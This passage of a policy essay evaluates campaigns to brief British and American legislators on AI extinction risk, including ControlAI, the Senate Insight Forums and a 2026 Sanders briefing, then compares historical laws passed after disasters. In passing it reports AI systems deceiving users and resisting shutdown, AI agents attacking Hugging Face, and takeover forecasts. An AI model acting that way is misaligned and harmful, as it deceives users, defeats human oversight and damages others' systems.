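| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a group of Conservative MPs | over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters | about 50 Conservative MPs | about 3 years | 0.5–2, informal |
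| Results UK | Joined cross-party groups on development | over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors | about 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Promised to vote with the climate in mind | 223,737 voters | about 12 months | unknown |

They conclude that ControlAI, at about 94 parliamentarians a year, was among the fastest of these campaigns. It also had none of the advantages they looked for, such as founders from inside Parliament, a celebrity supporter or a public that already cared. The People's Pledge, by contrast, had a wealthy Labour donor as its chairman, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days.

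The two authors declare a potential conflict of interest. They belong to the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI. Some ControlAI staff founded the group and are members, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft. The authors published their work partly to invite criticism, but by June 2026 nobody had commented on the forum.

Some of their numbers need checking. They count from December 2024, while García Martínez dates the first briefings and requests to September. Counting from September lowers ControlAI's rate to about 75 a year, below that of the People's Pledge.

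Of the 125 parliamentarians who signed, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and did not vote at Westminster. The other 93 were split almost equally between the two Houses, so ControlAI had about 46 MPs, or 35 a year on the assessors' timetable. Zero Hour, which the assessors consider the most similar campaign, also gained about 35 MPs a year. It had fewer staff working on Parliament but 75,000 registered supporters to call on. The People's Pledge gained 87 MPs in its single year, and the Big Ask averaged about 118 a year.

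Counting only MPs is somewhat unfair to ControlAI, since more than half of its briefings were with other people. Climate change and Europe were also familiar subjects. As far as the assessors could find, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI before this campaign. ControlAI is a small group, and it did well to get 46 MPs to do the same on a subject most of them barely knew, though the figures do not show that it did better than every comparable campaign.

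The assessors also recommend more funding for ControlAI as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Their comparison can't support that, because it contains no budgets and measures signatures instead of risk. A reader who commented on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* was glad that ControlAI had stopped campaigning on deepfakes, but thought it still very much undecided whether calling for an immediate moratorium worked better than winning support for better safety tests and for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government.

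### Would they have signed anyway?

ControlAI has no control group, so its 48.5 per cent includes any support it would have gained without the briefings. Zelizer could subtract the signatures that bills gained without his help, but nobody knows the equivalent number for ControlAI.

ControlAI says it approached all British lawmakers, but García Martínez's percentages imply that only about 59 of the 650 MPs, or their staff, had received an introductory briefing by February 2026. MPs who accept a meeting are probably more worried or more curious about technology than those who don't reply. If ControlAI briefed all the others, it should expect far fewer than half of them to sign.

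Parliamentarians were hearing similar warnings elsewhere. In October 2025, the head of MI5 included loss of control among potential future threats, according to the House of Lords Library, which prepares background papers for peers. García Martínez thinks that sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI development made her job easier. The assessors accept that some signatories might have reached the same view without a briefing.

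The best evidence that ControlAI's briefings influenced parliamentarians is that many of them knew little about the subject beforehand. García Martínez reports that they were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive users or resist being shut down, no engineer programmed them to do it. Someone who signs a statement soon after first hearing of a problem probably wasn't about to sign one anyway. MPs and staffers familiar with Parliament had also wrongly predicted that the statement would fail. The assessors add that only British legislators were speaking out about extinction in this way, although people in other countries read much the same news. This is weaker evidence, because Britain had hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and both main parties had backed its AI Security Institute.

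So the briefings probably did cause many of the signatures. This somewhat supports the idea that ignorance holds legislators back, at least from taking an easy first step. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. One critic, commenting on García Martínez's first account, worried that if officials are this easy to move, lobbyists with something attractive to offer will move them further. Another reader replied that this would be true only if parliamentarians followed whoever reached them first. The critic's worry is reasonable when a signature follows one 45-minute meeting with one side. ControlAI could find out whether the support lasts by asking early signatories, a year or two later, whether they still agree and what they have done about it.

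Elections also remove supporters. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs before the 2024 general election and 49 after it. ControlAI's support comes from several parties, which partly protects it from one party's defeat.

### The Lords debates and the government's answer

In January 2026 peers raised the threat from superintelligence in two House of Lords debates, one of them about an international moratorium. They pressed ministers on the government's plans and asked whether it would consider a prohibition. ControlAI counts both debates among its results. It had briefed many peers, and some of its staff were invited to watch one debate and did so. But MI5's warning and other official reports had given peers other reasons to discuss the subject.

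The following month, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the major military powers have their own reasons to agree to a pause, because they could lose control of military systems that depend on AI. He pointed out that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in, but that companies showed no sign of doing this by themselves. Hunt admitted that it was a bad time for global agreements. The Lords Library was more cautious about the danger, saying it is uncertain how likely loss of control is and how much damage it would do.

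A debate puts an issue on the record and obliges a minister to answer, but it doesn't change the law. The same supporters have also tried to change the law, through amendment NC12, which would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres and AI models in an emergency, and through the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. In Herweg's terms, the campaign helped open an agenda window. Opening a decision window would require support from the government, which controls most of the Commons timetable and whose ministers ControlAI has rarely met.

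The assessors found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, and about one involving ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, industry outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. The assessors concede that the comparison is not like for like, because companies concentrate on ministers and ControlAI on ordinary MPs and peers. Ministers are also supposed to meet companies, and many of the meetings may have been about investment or public services instead of regulation. ControlAI has had some access to government, since it has briefed the prime minister's office and given it a draft bill.

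The statement makes one request of the government, which is to introduce the binding regulation it promised. By September 2026, two years after ControlAI began asking for signatures, the government had not done so. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that it had also rejected the emergency shutdown power. Stan adds that it answered the letter from more than 70 MPs and peers by saying that a ban was not the right approach. The assessors acknowledge that many campaigns stall between gaining support in Parliament and getting a law. The Big Ask did get its law, but it had the signatures of 64 per cent of MPs, compared with about 7 per cent for ControlAI, and an alliance of more than 100 organisations.

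### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has since taken the method abroad. By August 2026 it said it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, up from the 279 it reported in March (ControlAI, 2026).

Canada is the most informative case because ControlAI began with a stronger request there. The newer version of its *Campaign Statement* calls for an international "trust but verify" agreement to prohibit superintelligence. By May 2026, a single employee had met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in roughly nine months, and by August more than 30 Canadian lawmakers supported the campaign. If the total was only slightly above 30, the rate was at most about three in ten, and it was lower if the employee held many more meetings over the summer. That is close to the early British rate, even though the Canadian request is harder to agree to. The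 method evidently doesn't depend on García Martínez or on Westminster, though one staff member in one country is a small test.

ControlAI also says its work led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses it names include its founder, Andrea Miotti, and several other people known for warning about advanced AI, such as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Crowley and colleagues also found in their congressional trial that committees will accept help in finding experts, but the organisers of that trial were not asking for a particular policy. A committee that relies on a campaign group for names could easily hear from only one side of a scientific dispute.

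In Germany, one staff member has also been briefing lawmakers, though the campaign is at an early stage. In the United States, the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. ControlAI therefore dealt mostly with aides, who can advise a member but cannot sign or vote. Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has also shared a draft bill with offices of both parties. The draft gives American aides a specific proposal to take to their members, which the first British parliamentarians to sign the statement did not have.

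## Expert education in Washington, from the 2023 forums to the 2026 Senate briefing

ControlAI's American staff have to ask for meetings one office at a time. In 2023, Senate leaders tried to teach the whole chamber at once. This was probably the largest attempt so far to educate a legislature about AI.

### Nine forums and a roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, ran the programme with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Their Senate AI Working Group began in the summer of 2023 with three educational briefings and the first classified briefing on AI for the entire Senate. That autumn it held nine "AI Insight Forums". The first was a general session, and the other eight covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, catastrophic risks, and national security. Only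 the forum on catastrophic risks was mainly about the dangers that ControlAI talks about.

Schumer thought committee hearings were not enough for AI, as Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023) notes. In a hearing, senators take turns questioning witnesses, often with the cameras in mind. Schumer wanted the forum guests to question each other "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", according to VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*. At the opening forum on 13 September, senators could submit questions only in writing. The format seems to have loosened by the third and fourth forums, where more than two dozen experts answered attendees' questions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*.

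FedScoop reported that about two-thirds of the Senate came to the first forum, a high turnout for an educational event. One participant in the series told Fortune (2023) that he had seen around 80 congressional staffers taking notes, and that senators who were not taking part dropped in to listen. The staffers may have been the most important audience, since staff do most of the reading in Congress.

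Most of the criticism was about who could attend. Fortune (2023) described a first guest list packed with AI executives, and the press and the public could not attend. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, although union and civil rights leaders came too. *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit* quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, who said the billionaires wanted "to lobby Congress behind closed doors with no questions asked". Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, had asked Schumer that June to open the meetings and publish the materials. They wrote in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that the Senate never released a comprehensive record.

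The participant who spoke to Fortune defended the closed doors, saying that the senators who came were trying to learn and nobody was looking for a partisan moment on television. That is plausible, but senators who know little about AI cannot easily tell when an executive is exaggerating, and the outside specialists who could tell were unable to listen. The Senate could have kept most of the cameras away and still let others check the claims by publishing a transcript a week later.

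The complaint about executives fits the first forum better than the whole series. According to Miller and Hendrix's *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (2024), the series drew more than 150 experts from industry, universities and civil society. Hickok and Rotenberg still consider the representation unbalanced.

The working group published its conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a roadmap, which did not include a bill. The roadmap gave recommendations to the committees responsible for each subject and encouraged them to agree on key definitions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Senate AI Working Group Releases Long-Anticipated Roadmap for AI Policy* (2024). Its best-known recommendation was to raise federal spending on AI research outside defence to at least $32 billion a year. The head of IBM praised the roadmap, but most of the reactions that Miller and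 Hendrix collected were critical. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said it "leads to a dead end". *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead* pointed out that the committees were at very different stages in understanding AI.

Greer was mostly right about what would follow. Schumer expected some AI bills to pass the Senate, and perhaps the House, by the end of 2024. According to Hickok and Rotenberg, bills on deceptive AI in elections, transparency in political advertising, safeguards for high-risk systems and personal data all failed, despite support from both parties. Congress has not adopted the $32 billion target either. In 2025 it did pass a law against posting intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. The roadmap had encouraged legislation on that subject, but the bill had its own sponsors,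 and victims campaigned for it, so the forums may deserve little credit.

Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think holding the forums in private contributed, because neither the press nor the public learned enough about the proposals to demand action. Secrecy probably wasn't a major cause, since Congress has held public hearings on data privacy for many years without passing a comprehensive law. Unlike Zelizer's briefings, the forums also gave legislators no bill to sign, which would have been a weakness even if they had been public. Eight months after the first session, senators received only a list of topics for committees to consider.

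Nobody tested what senators knew before and after the sessions, so the record doesn't show that they learned nothing. What they did learn may have gone out of date quickly. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* claims that many of the advances they heard about are now obsolete. It also says Congress paid AI little attention afterwards, until Anthropic announced in 2026 that its Mythos model was too good at breaking into computer systems to release publicly. The second claim is too strong, since Congress argued in 2025 about blocking state AI laws. Still, a senator who learned in 2023 what chatbots could do would have needed another lesson by 2026 to understand AI agents that carry out attacks on their own.

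### A lobby that ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) did have a specific request. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, said its mission was "to directly convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation". In 2025, under the name Mass_Driver, he published a series of posts on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk. In the first, which was partly an appeal for donations, he wrote that CAIP's usual kinds of donor had turned it down and that it would have to close within 30 days without new money.

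In the rest of the series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argues that good policy ideas don't spread or become law by themselves, so somebody has to sell them. He estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate, and that fewer than 60 people in the United States worked full time on AI governance advocacy. He thinks the ratio should be reversed, because most of the research is too abstract to help anyone trying to get a bill through Congress.

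He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the ratio is weak evidence by itself. Fifty advocates can all use the same good study, but each can attend only one meeting at a time, so the right ratio is unclear. The experiments on legislators partly support his conclusion, though, since most of the effects on bills came from meetings rather than written material.

CAIP closed in 2025. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a post from that September, attributes the closure partly to CAIP's own mistakes, including in hiring, and partly to funders, who it says set an unreasonably high bar for advocacy and favoured research. Funders could reply that advocacy needs a higher bar because a bad meeting may put an office off the subject for years, whereas a bad paper usually goes unread. Green-Lowe had warned that closing would damage CAIP's relationships in Congress and make it harder for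 later advocates to get a hearing. Less than a year after the post appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Congress suddenly wanted to talk about AI safety. CAIP would have been well placed to help if it had spent those months visiting offices, but its staff had moved on.

### Fellows and courses

Fellowships avoid some of these problems, because the fellow works inside the office. Since 2016, TechCongress has placed more than 100 engineers and other technical people with members and committees of Congress, usually for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, places people with expertise in AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its main early funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has spent heavily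 on reducing risks from advanced AI.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI in important congressional offices through a programme funded by Open Philanthropy. Critics in the article worried that a billionaire's network was steering Congress towards speculative future dangers and licensing rules that would favour large companies. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that fellows work for the offices that host them. In December Politico reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, had helped pay for AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in the Senate.

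The programmes' defence is reasonable, but a funder does not need to give a fellow instructions if it has already influenced who gets chosen. Someone who has spent five years studying catastrophic risk will notice that risk in a draft bill, while someone from a cloud computing company will notice the cost of compliance. Offices can guard against this by asking who pays and by taking advice from people with different backgrounds. Congress could remove the question about donors by paying the fellows itself, but it has not even funded the reopening of its own technology office.

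Fellows also leave, like most of the interns and temporary staff whom offices rely on. Some fellows take permanent jobs in Congress, which may be the programmes' most lasting result. Universities offer shorter training, such as Stanford's boot camp on AI for congressional staff. A course can teach an aide how developers train a model, but it doesn't add a worker to the office as a fellowship does. Neither kind of programme seems to have been tested in a controlled trial, and the number of people placed or taught measures a programme's size, not its effect on laws.

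### An hour with Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, was trying to interest his colleagues in AI risk before anything went wrong. On 29 April 2026 he hosted a panel in the Capitol and livestreamed it for about 75 minutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that two of the four speakers joined from China, and that all four thought prominent warnings about extinction were not overstated. Sanders complained that there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate.

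In September 2026, with the Hugging Face attack in the news, Sanders invited members of both parties to a private briefing. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the attack. The briefing was planned to last one hour, and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

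The briefing took place on 16 September. It was not a hearing, so the speakers gave no sworn testimony and there is no transcript, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026). Public accounts therefore rely on what people told reporters afterwards. The fullest is SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a Korean report that draws on NBC News and AFP. It says almost everyone who came was a Democrat, and John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican.

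When a reporter asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He argued that AI systems now help to design better AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that the process would get out of control unless people slowed it down. He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl". Warren said afterwards that only minutes were left to get meaningful control of AI agents. Kennedy said that even a 1 per cent chance of AI endangering humanity should be taken seriously, but he did not think Congress was ready to attempt a worldwide solution.

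Hinton's deadline is a forecast, and the public accounts give only a general argument for it. A short deadline is a good way to get a busy legislator to act, but it could make offices less likely to believe later briefers. If September 2027 arrives without a disaster, some will count Hinton's warning among the false alarms they hear every week, even if the danger has grown.

Executives had dominated the guest list at the first Insight Forum, but every speaker at the briefing was known for warning about AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* lists some of their earlier statements. Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from AI within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Tegmark's institute published the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Cotra wrote in 2022 that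 unchecked development would probably end in an AI takeover. They may be right, but senators would have had to consult other people to learn why some researchers disagree.

Sanders's role as host may also have put Republicans off. KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that he told a rally of AI critics the day before the briefing that he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Any senator who accepted his invitation could therefore expect to hear the case for the ban. Schumer's forums had two Republican hosts and drew most of the Senate. Zelizer's results on bipartisan discussion suggest that Sanders might have done better with a Republican co-host and a smaller role for himself.

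### After the briefing

Six days before the briefing, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. The Republican leader, John Thune, was in the talks, along with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Maria Cantwell. Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, told NBC News that he hoped to advance a bill on catastrophic risks but was not sure the parties could agree.

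By 29 September the Senate's bipartisan AI safety talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill from them before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass a separate bill, on shutting down AI agents, by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their ban on 23 September. The House had left Washington until after the election, and PBS News' *Jeffries calls on Republicans to stay in Washington* (2026) shows the Democratic leader complaining about it the day after the briefing.

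The briefing did not start the talks or save them. But an hour with a few dozen legislators could hardly settle a dispute between the parties seven weeks before an election, so it would be unfair to call the briefing a failure. Most of the Republicans whose votes mattered did not attend, so nobody found out whether the speakers could have persuaded them.

Knowing more about the danger might not have changed their minds. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Someone who believes everything Hinton says about recursive self-improvement could still hold this view, or hold it more firmly, because the first country to reach superintelligence would have a great advantage. To answer Johnson, a briefer has to explain whether China would accept limits and how anyone could verify them. Sanders's April panel, with its two Chinese speakers,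 came closer to doing that than the September briefing.

### Whom Congress hears on an unfamiliar subject

Hinton and Tegmark are academics, and academics have an advantage when a subject is new to Congress. Dye, in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, studied the expert witnesses at congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021. To measure how unfamiliar a hearing's subject was, he compared its summary from the Policy Agendas Project, an academic research project, with the summaries of all earlier hearings on the same policy topic. He counted new and established terms. In case a hearing discussed an old problem in different words, he also used a language model technique that places texts with similar meanings close together.

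By all these measures, academics made up a larger share of the witnesses when the subject was new, while think tanks, federal agencies and Congress's own research agencies made up a larger share as it became established. Dye attributes this to incentives. Universities reward professors for original work, whether or not politicians want it. Think tanks have to show donors that people in power are using their research, and agencies have to protect their budgets, so both avoid problems that may never reach the political agenda. When one of those problems suddenly does, professors are the ones who have already studied it.

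CAIP's history fits this explanation. The advocacy group took up its subject before Congress was very interested, and it ran out of donors. ControlAI and Horizon have survived, though, because a few wealthy funders paid for work on risks that most politicians ignored. Dye's account also conflicts with Green-Lowe's wish to turn researchers into advocates. If everyone studying AI governance worked only on bills that Congress might pass this year, they would have less to offer when something happens that nobody drafted a bill for.

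AI differs from most of the subjects in these hearings because companies build the frontier models and control access to much of the evidence about them. The best-informed witness on how a model behaves is therefore often an employee of its developer, and Schumer's guest list reflects this. A professor may have thought about loss of control for longer than the company's lobbyist and still not know what happened in its internal tests last month. Cotra was useful to the senators because she had investigated an actual incident. Dye's counts also cover only who testified, not who had influence, and they stop before ChatGPT.

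### Education and lobbying

Companies can talk to Congress without waiting for a hearing. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that supports AI regulation, counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, most of them for companies or trade associations. This count isn't comparable with Green-Lowe's estimate of full-time advocates, which is less than a fiftieth as large, because Public Citizen included anyone who reported AI among their subjects, such as a hospital lobbyist who spent an afternoon on medical software. Most of the people it counted did not work on the risks of frontier models. Even so, companies may talk every week to a congressional office that hears from Hinton for only an hour.

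Companies can also fund super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. A briefing can inform an undecided legislator but gives her no protection from an advertising campaign if she votes for a bill the donors dislike. The money may also influence votes without changing anyone's beliefs, which makes its effect hard to detect in a survey.

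Both sides have money, and safety groups lobby too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards. CAIP existed to get bills passed, and ControlAI has shown offices a draft bill of its own. Such meetings are not neutral, even when they are called education. The service that Crowley and colleagues tested came closer to neutral education, because the offices chose the questions.

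Legislators can still learn from people who want something from them. Many of the staffers Kirshenbaum interviewed valued lobbyists for their knowledge. A non-profit that would not lose money under a rule is different from a company that would, but it still has donors and convictions, and it can be sincerely wrong. Offices would do better to ask anyone who briefs them, paid or not, to name the strongest expert on the other side, and then to call that person.

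Schumer will soon have another chance to organise expert education for the whole Senate. Democrats won control in November 2026, and NPR's *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO's closed-door questioning. And, remembering Warren Buffett* (2026) reports that their senators chose him as majority leader on 1 December. Hickok and Rotenberg had asked whoever won to hold public hearings early in the new Congress, with workers, parents and independent scientists among the witnesses, and to set a timetable for legislation. Schumer will need to teach Republicans as well as his own party, because his 56 seats are four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate.

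## Historical cases of laws passed with and without a disaster

Neither party alone has enough senators to end debate on an AI bill. Many people who want such a law think a disaster would supply the missing votes. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), an article on the American drug law of 1938, says scholars commonly hold that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In the usual account, a dramatic event angers the public, which pushes politicians to regulate.

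Legislatures have passed laws without a disaster in several cases, and in several others a disaster did not lead to a law. Disasters are therefore neither necessary for legislation, as the strict version of this claim holds, nor sufficient, as some people imply.

| Proposal | First bill or official report | Disaster | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US drug safety law | 1933 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Law, 1938 |
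| US drug amendments | 1961 | Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Law, 1962 |
| US oil spill law | mid-1970s | Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Law, 1990 |
| UK embryo research law | 1984 | None | Law, 1990 |
| US genetic discrimination law | 1995 | None | Law, 2008 |
| UK climate law | 2005 | None | Law, 2008 |
| US background checks for gun sales | 1999 | Sandy Hook, 2012 | Senate blocked it, 2013 |
| US law on recombinant DNA | 1977 | None | No law |

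It is more useful to know how much a disaster raises the chance that a law passes, and how it affects an existing bill.

### The elixir and the drug bill

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, gathered a group to work on replacing the weak food and drug law of 1906. Most of its members were Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials and lawyers from his department. Cavers, one of the outsiders, later recounted the effort in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, describing "a campaign of attrition". Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill on 12 June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it beforehand. Congress finished work on it five years and one day after he introduced it.

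The FDA tried to educate legislators in the meantime. It could not legally spend public money to influence Congress on a pending bill, so it put together an exhibition of dangerous and useless products that were legal to sell. A journalist named it the "Chamber of Horrors". One exhibit was Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold to diabetics, who would die if they took it instead of insulin. In 1935 the Senate still voted 44 to 29 for amendments that would have stopped the FDA from seizing most products of this kind in more than one place at a time. The makers of food, drugs and cosmetics had factories or shops in every congressional district, and newspapers depended on their advertising.

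By March 1937 the Senate had passed a version of the bill twice and the House once. The chambers had failed to agree in 1936, mainly because the House wanted the Federal Trade Commission rather than the FDA to police advertising.

That autumn, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections. The drug was dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and the company's laboratory had checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and smell. *Elixirs, diluents* puts the death toll at 105. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Ballentine (1981) explains in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the agency would have had no power to recover the drug if the label had said "solution".

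Cavers thought these deaths could well have happened under any earlier version of the bill that had been waiting since 1933, which would only have given the FDA a better reason to seize the drug afterwards. Copeland therefore wrote a separate bill that barred companies from selling a new drug until the government found it "not unsafe". The 1933 group had not proposed a general licensing system, which Cavers considered politically impossible and perhaps beyond the science of the time. Copeland's much narrower bill passed the Senate without debate in May 1938, and a similar clause went into the main bill. The final law was weaker than his proposal because it let a company sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

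The deaths helped the rest of the bill much less. In March 1938 Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as industry wanted. In June the House passed a clause that would have let any of more than 80 federal district courts suspend an FDA rule nationwide. Apple growers had demanded it because they feared stricter limits on traces of the insecticide lead arsenate. The agriculture secretary said keeping the 1906 law would be better than accepting the clause. Negotiators from the two chambers softened it just before the final vote.

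According to FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, public outcry "propelled the bill itself through Congress". But Cavers, who was there, wrote that there was seldom reason to doubt that Congress would pass some law, and that the public hardly noticed the bill. Five months after President Roosevelt signed it, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of it. Cavers admitted to being a biased judge, but his account explains why the apple growers could still win a vote in the House seven months after the deaths. The disaster probably made the law pass somewhat sooner. The clearest effect of the disaster was the clause on new drugs, which turned out to be one of the most important in the act.

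### Thalidomide and the bill about prices

Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on the drug industry in 1959. According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), he was mainly interested in prices and misleading advertising. He introduced a bill in 1961, but it made little progress against opposition from drug companies and the American Medical Association.

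Meanwhile, a company had applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it because she considered the safety data inadequate. In November 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, publicly linked the drug to severe birth defects, and by March 1962 many countries had banned it. Congress paid little attention until July, when Kefauver alerted the press. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* says he did so to revive his bill, which he later said had been losing momentum. Americans then learned that the company had already given the unapproved drug to more than 1,200 doctors, who had given it to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of them were pregnant, and 17 babies in the United States were born with defects linked to the drug.

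Both houses passed Kefauver's bill unanimously on 2 October 1962, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later. *Orphans in the Market* notes that Congress had removed most of the bill's original provisions for increasing price competition. In their place, Kefauver had added clauses drafted by the FDA to prevent another thalidomide. Companies now had to wait for the agency's approval before selling a new drug, which closed the 60-day gap left in 1938. They also had to prove that the drug worked and get the informed consent of people in trials.

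Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* excerpts an article by two critics of the 1962 law, who find it ironic that thalidomide led to a test of effectiveness. Thalidomide worked as intended, so such a test would not have stopped it, and the FDA could already have rejected it as unsafe under the 1938 act. That is a fair objection to the effectiveness rule, but not to the whole law. The new rules on trials dealt with the way thalidomide had reached pregnant Americans. Before 1962, a company could give doctors an experimental drug fairly freely as long as the label called it experimental.

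The law also had drawbacks. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drug substances a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the following decade. Those averages don't show how many of the missing drugs would have helped patients. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the testing rules of 1938 and 1962 "prime examples of crisis-driven regulatory panic". It notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, so more animal tests might have given false reassurance. The amendments followed three years of hearings, so "panic" is a strange word for them, but the animal example shows that legislators who write rules soon after a disaster can choose a safeguard that would not have prevented it.

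### The Exxon Valdez and a dispute over preemption

Congress had tried since the mid-1970s to replace a patchwork of laws on who pays for oil spills. The main obstacle was the House's demand for a federal limit on liability that would override stricter state laws. Senators from coastal states, including George Mitchell of Maine, refused to accept it. In 1986 Congress created a trust fund to pay for cleaning up spills, but it did not authorise anyone to collect or spend the money.

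On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Mitchell had become Senate majority leader that January. In June there were three more spills within about a day of each other, in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and the Houston Ship Channel. In August 1990 both chambers passed the final text of the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against it. The act raised the limits on what a spiller has to pay, put the trust fund into operation and left the states free to set stricter rules. It also required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out older ships over the next 25 years.

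Much of the text on liability and compensation came from earlier bills. The spill weakened the case for preemption, because it was hard to argue in 1989 that the states were asking too much of oil companies. It also led Congress to include a costly engineering rule that shipping companies had resisted for years. It is impossible to say how much of the credit belongs to the spill and how much to Mitchell's promotion, since they came less than three months apart.

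### What replaced a crisis in Britain

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. Her birth caused a sensation and some alarm, but nobody was hurt. In 1982 the government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. The committee's 1984 report recommended a licensing body for fertility clinics and embryo research, and a ban on keeping a research embryo alive for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

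Parliament took another six years to act. A private member's bill from Enoch Powell, which would have banned embryo research, did much to keep the issue under discussion. MPs voted for it by 238 to 66 in February 1985, but its opponents stopped it by using up the available time. Scientists had seen how close they were to losing, so they set up a campaign group, Progress, and explained to MPs what the research was for, such as preventing inherited diseases. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists started a voluntary licensing scheme, which gave clinics several years of practice with inspections before the law required them.

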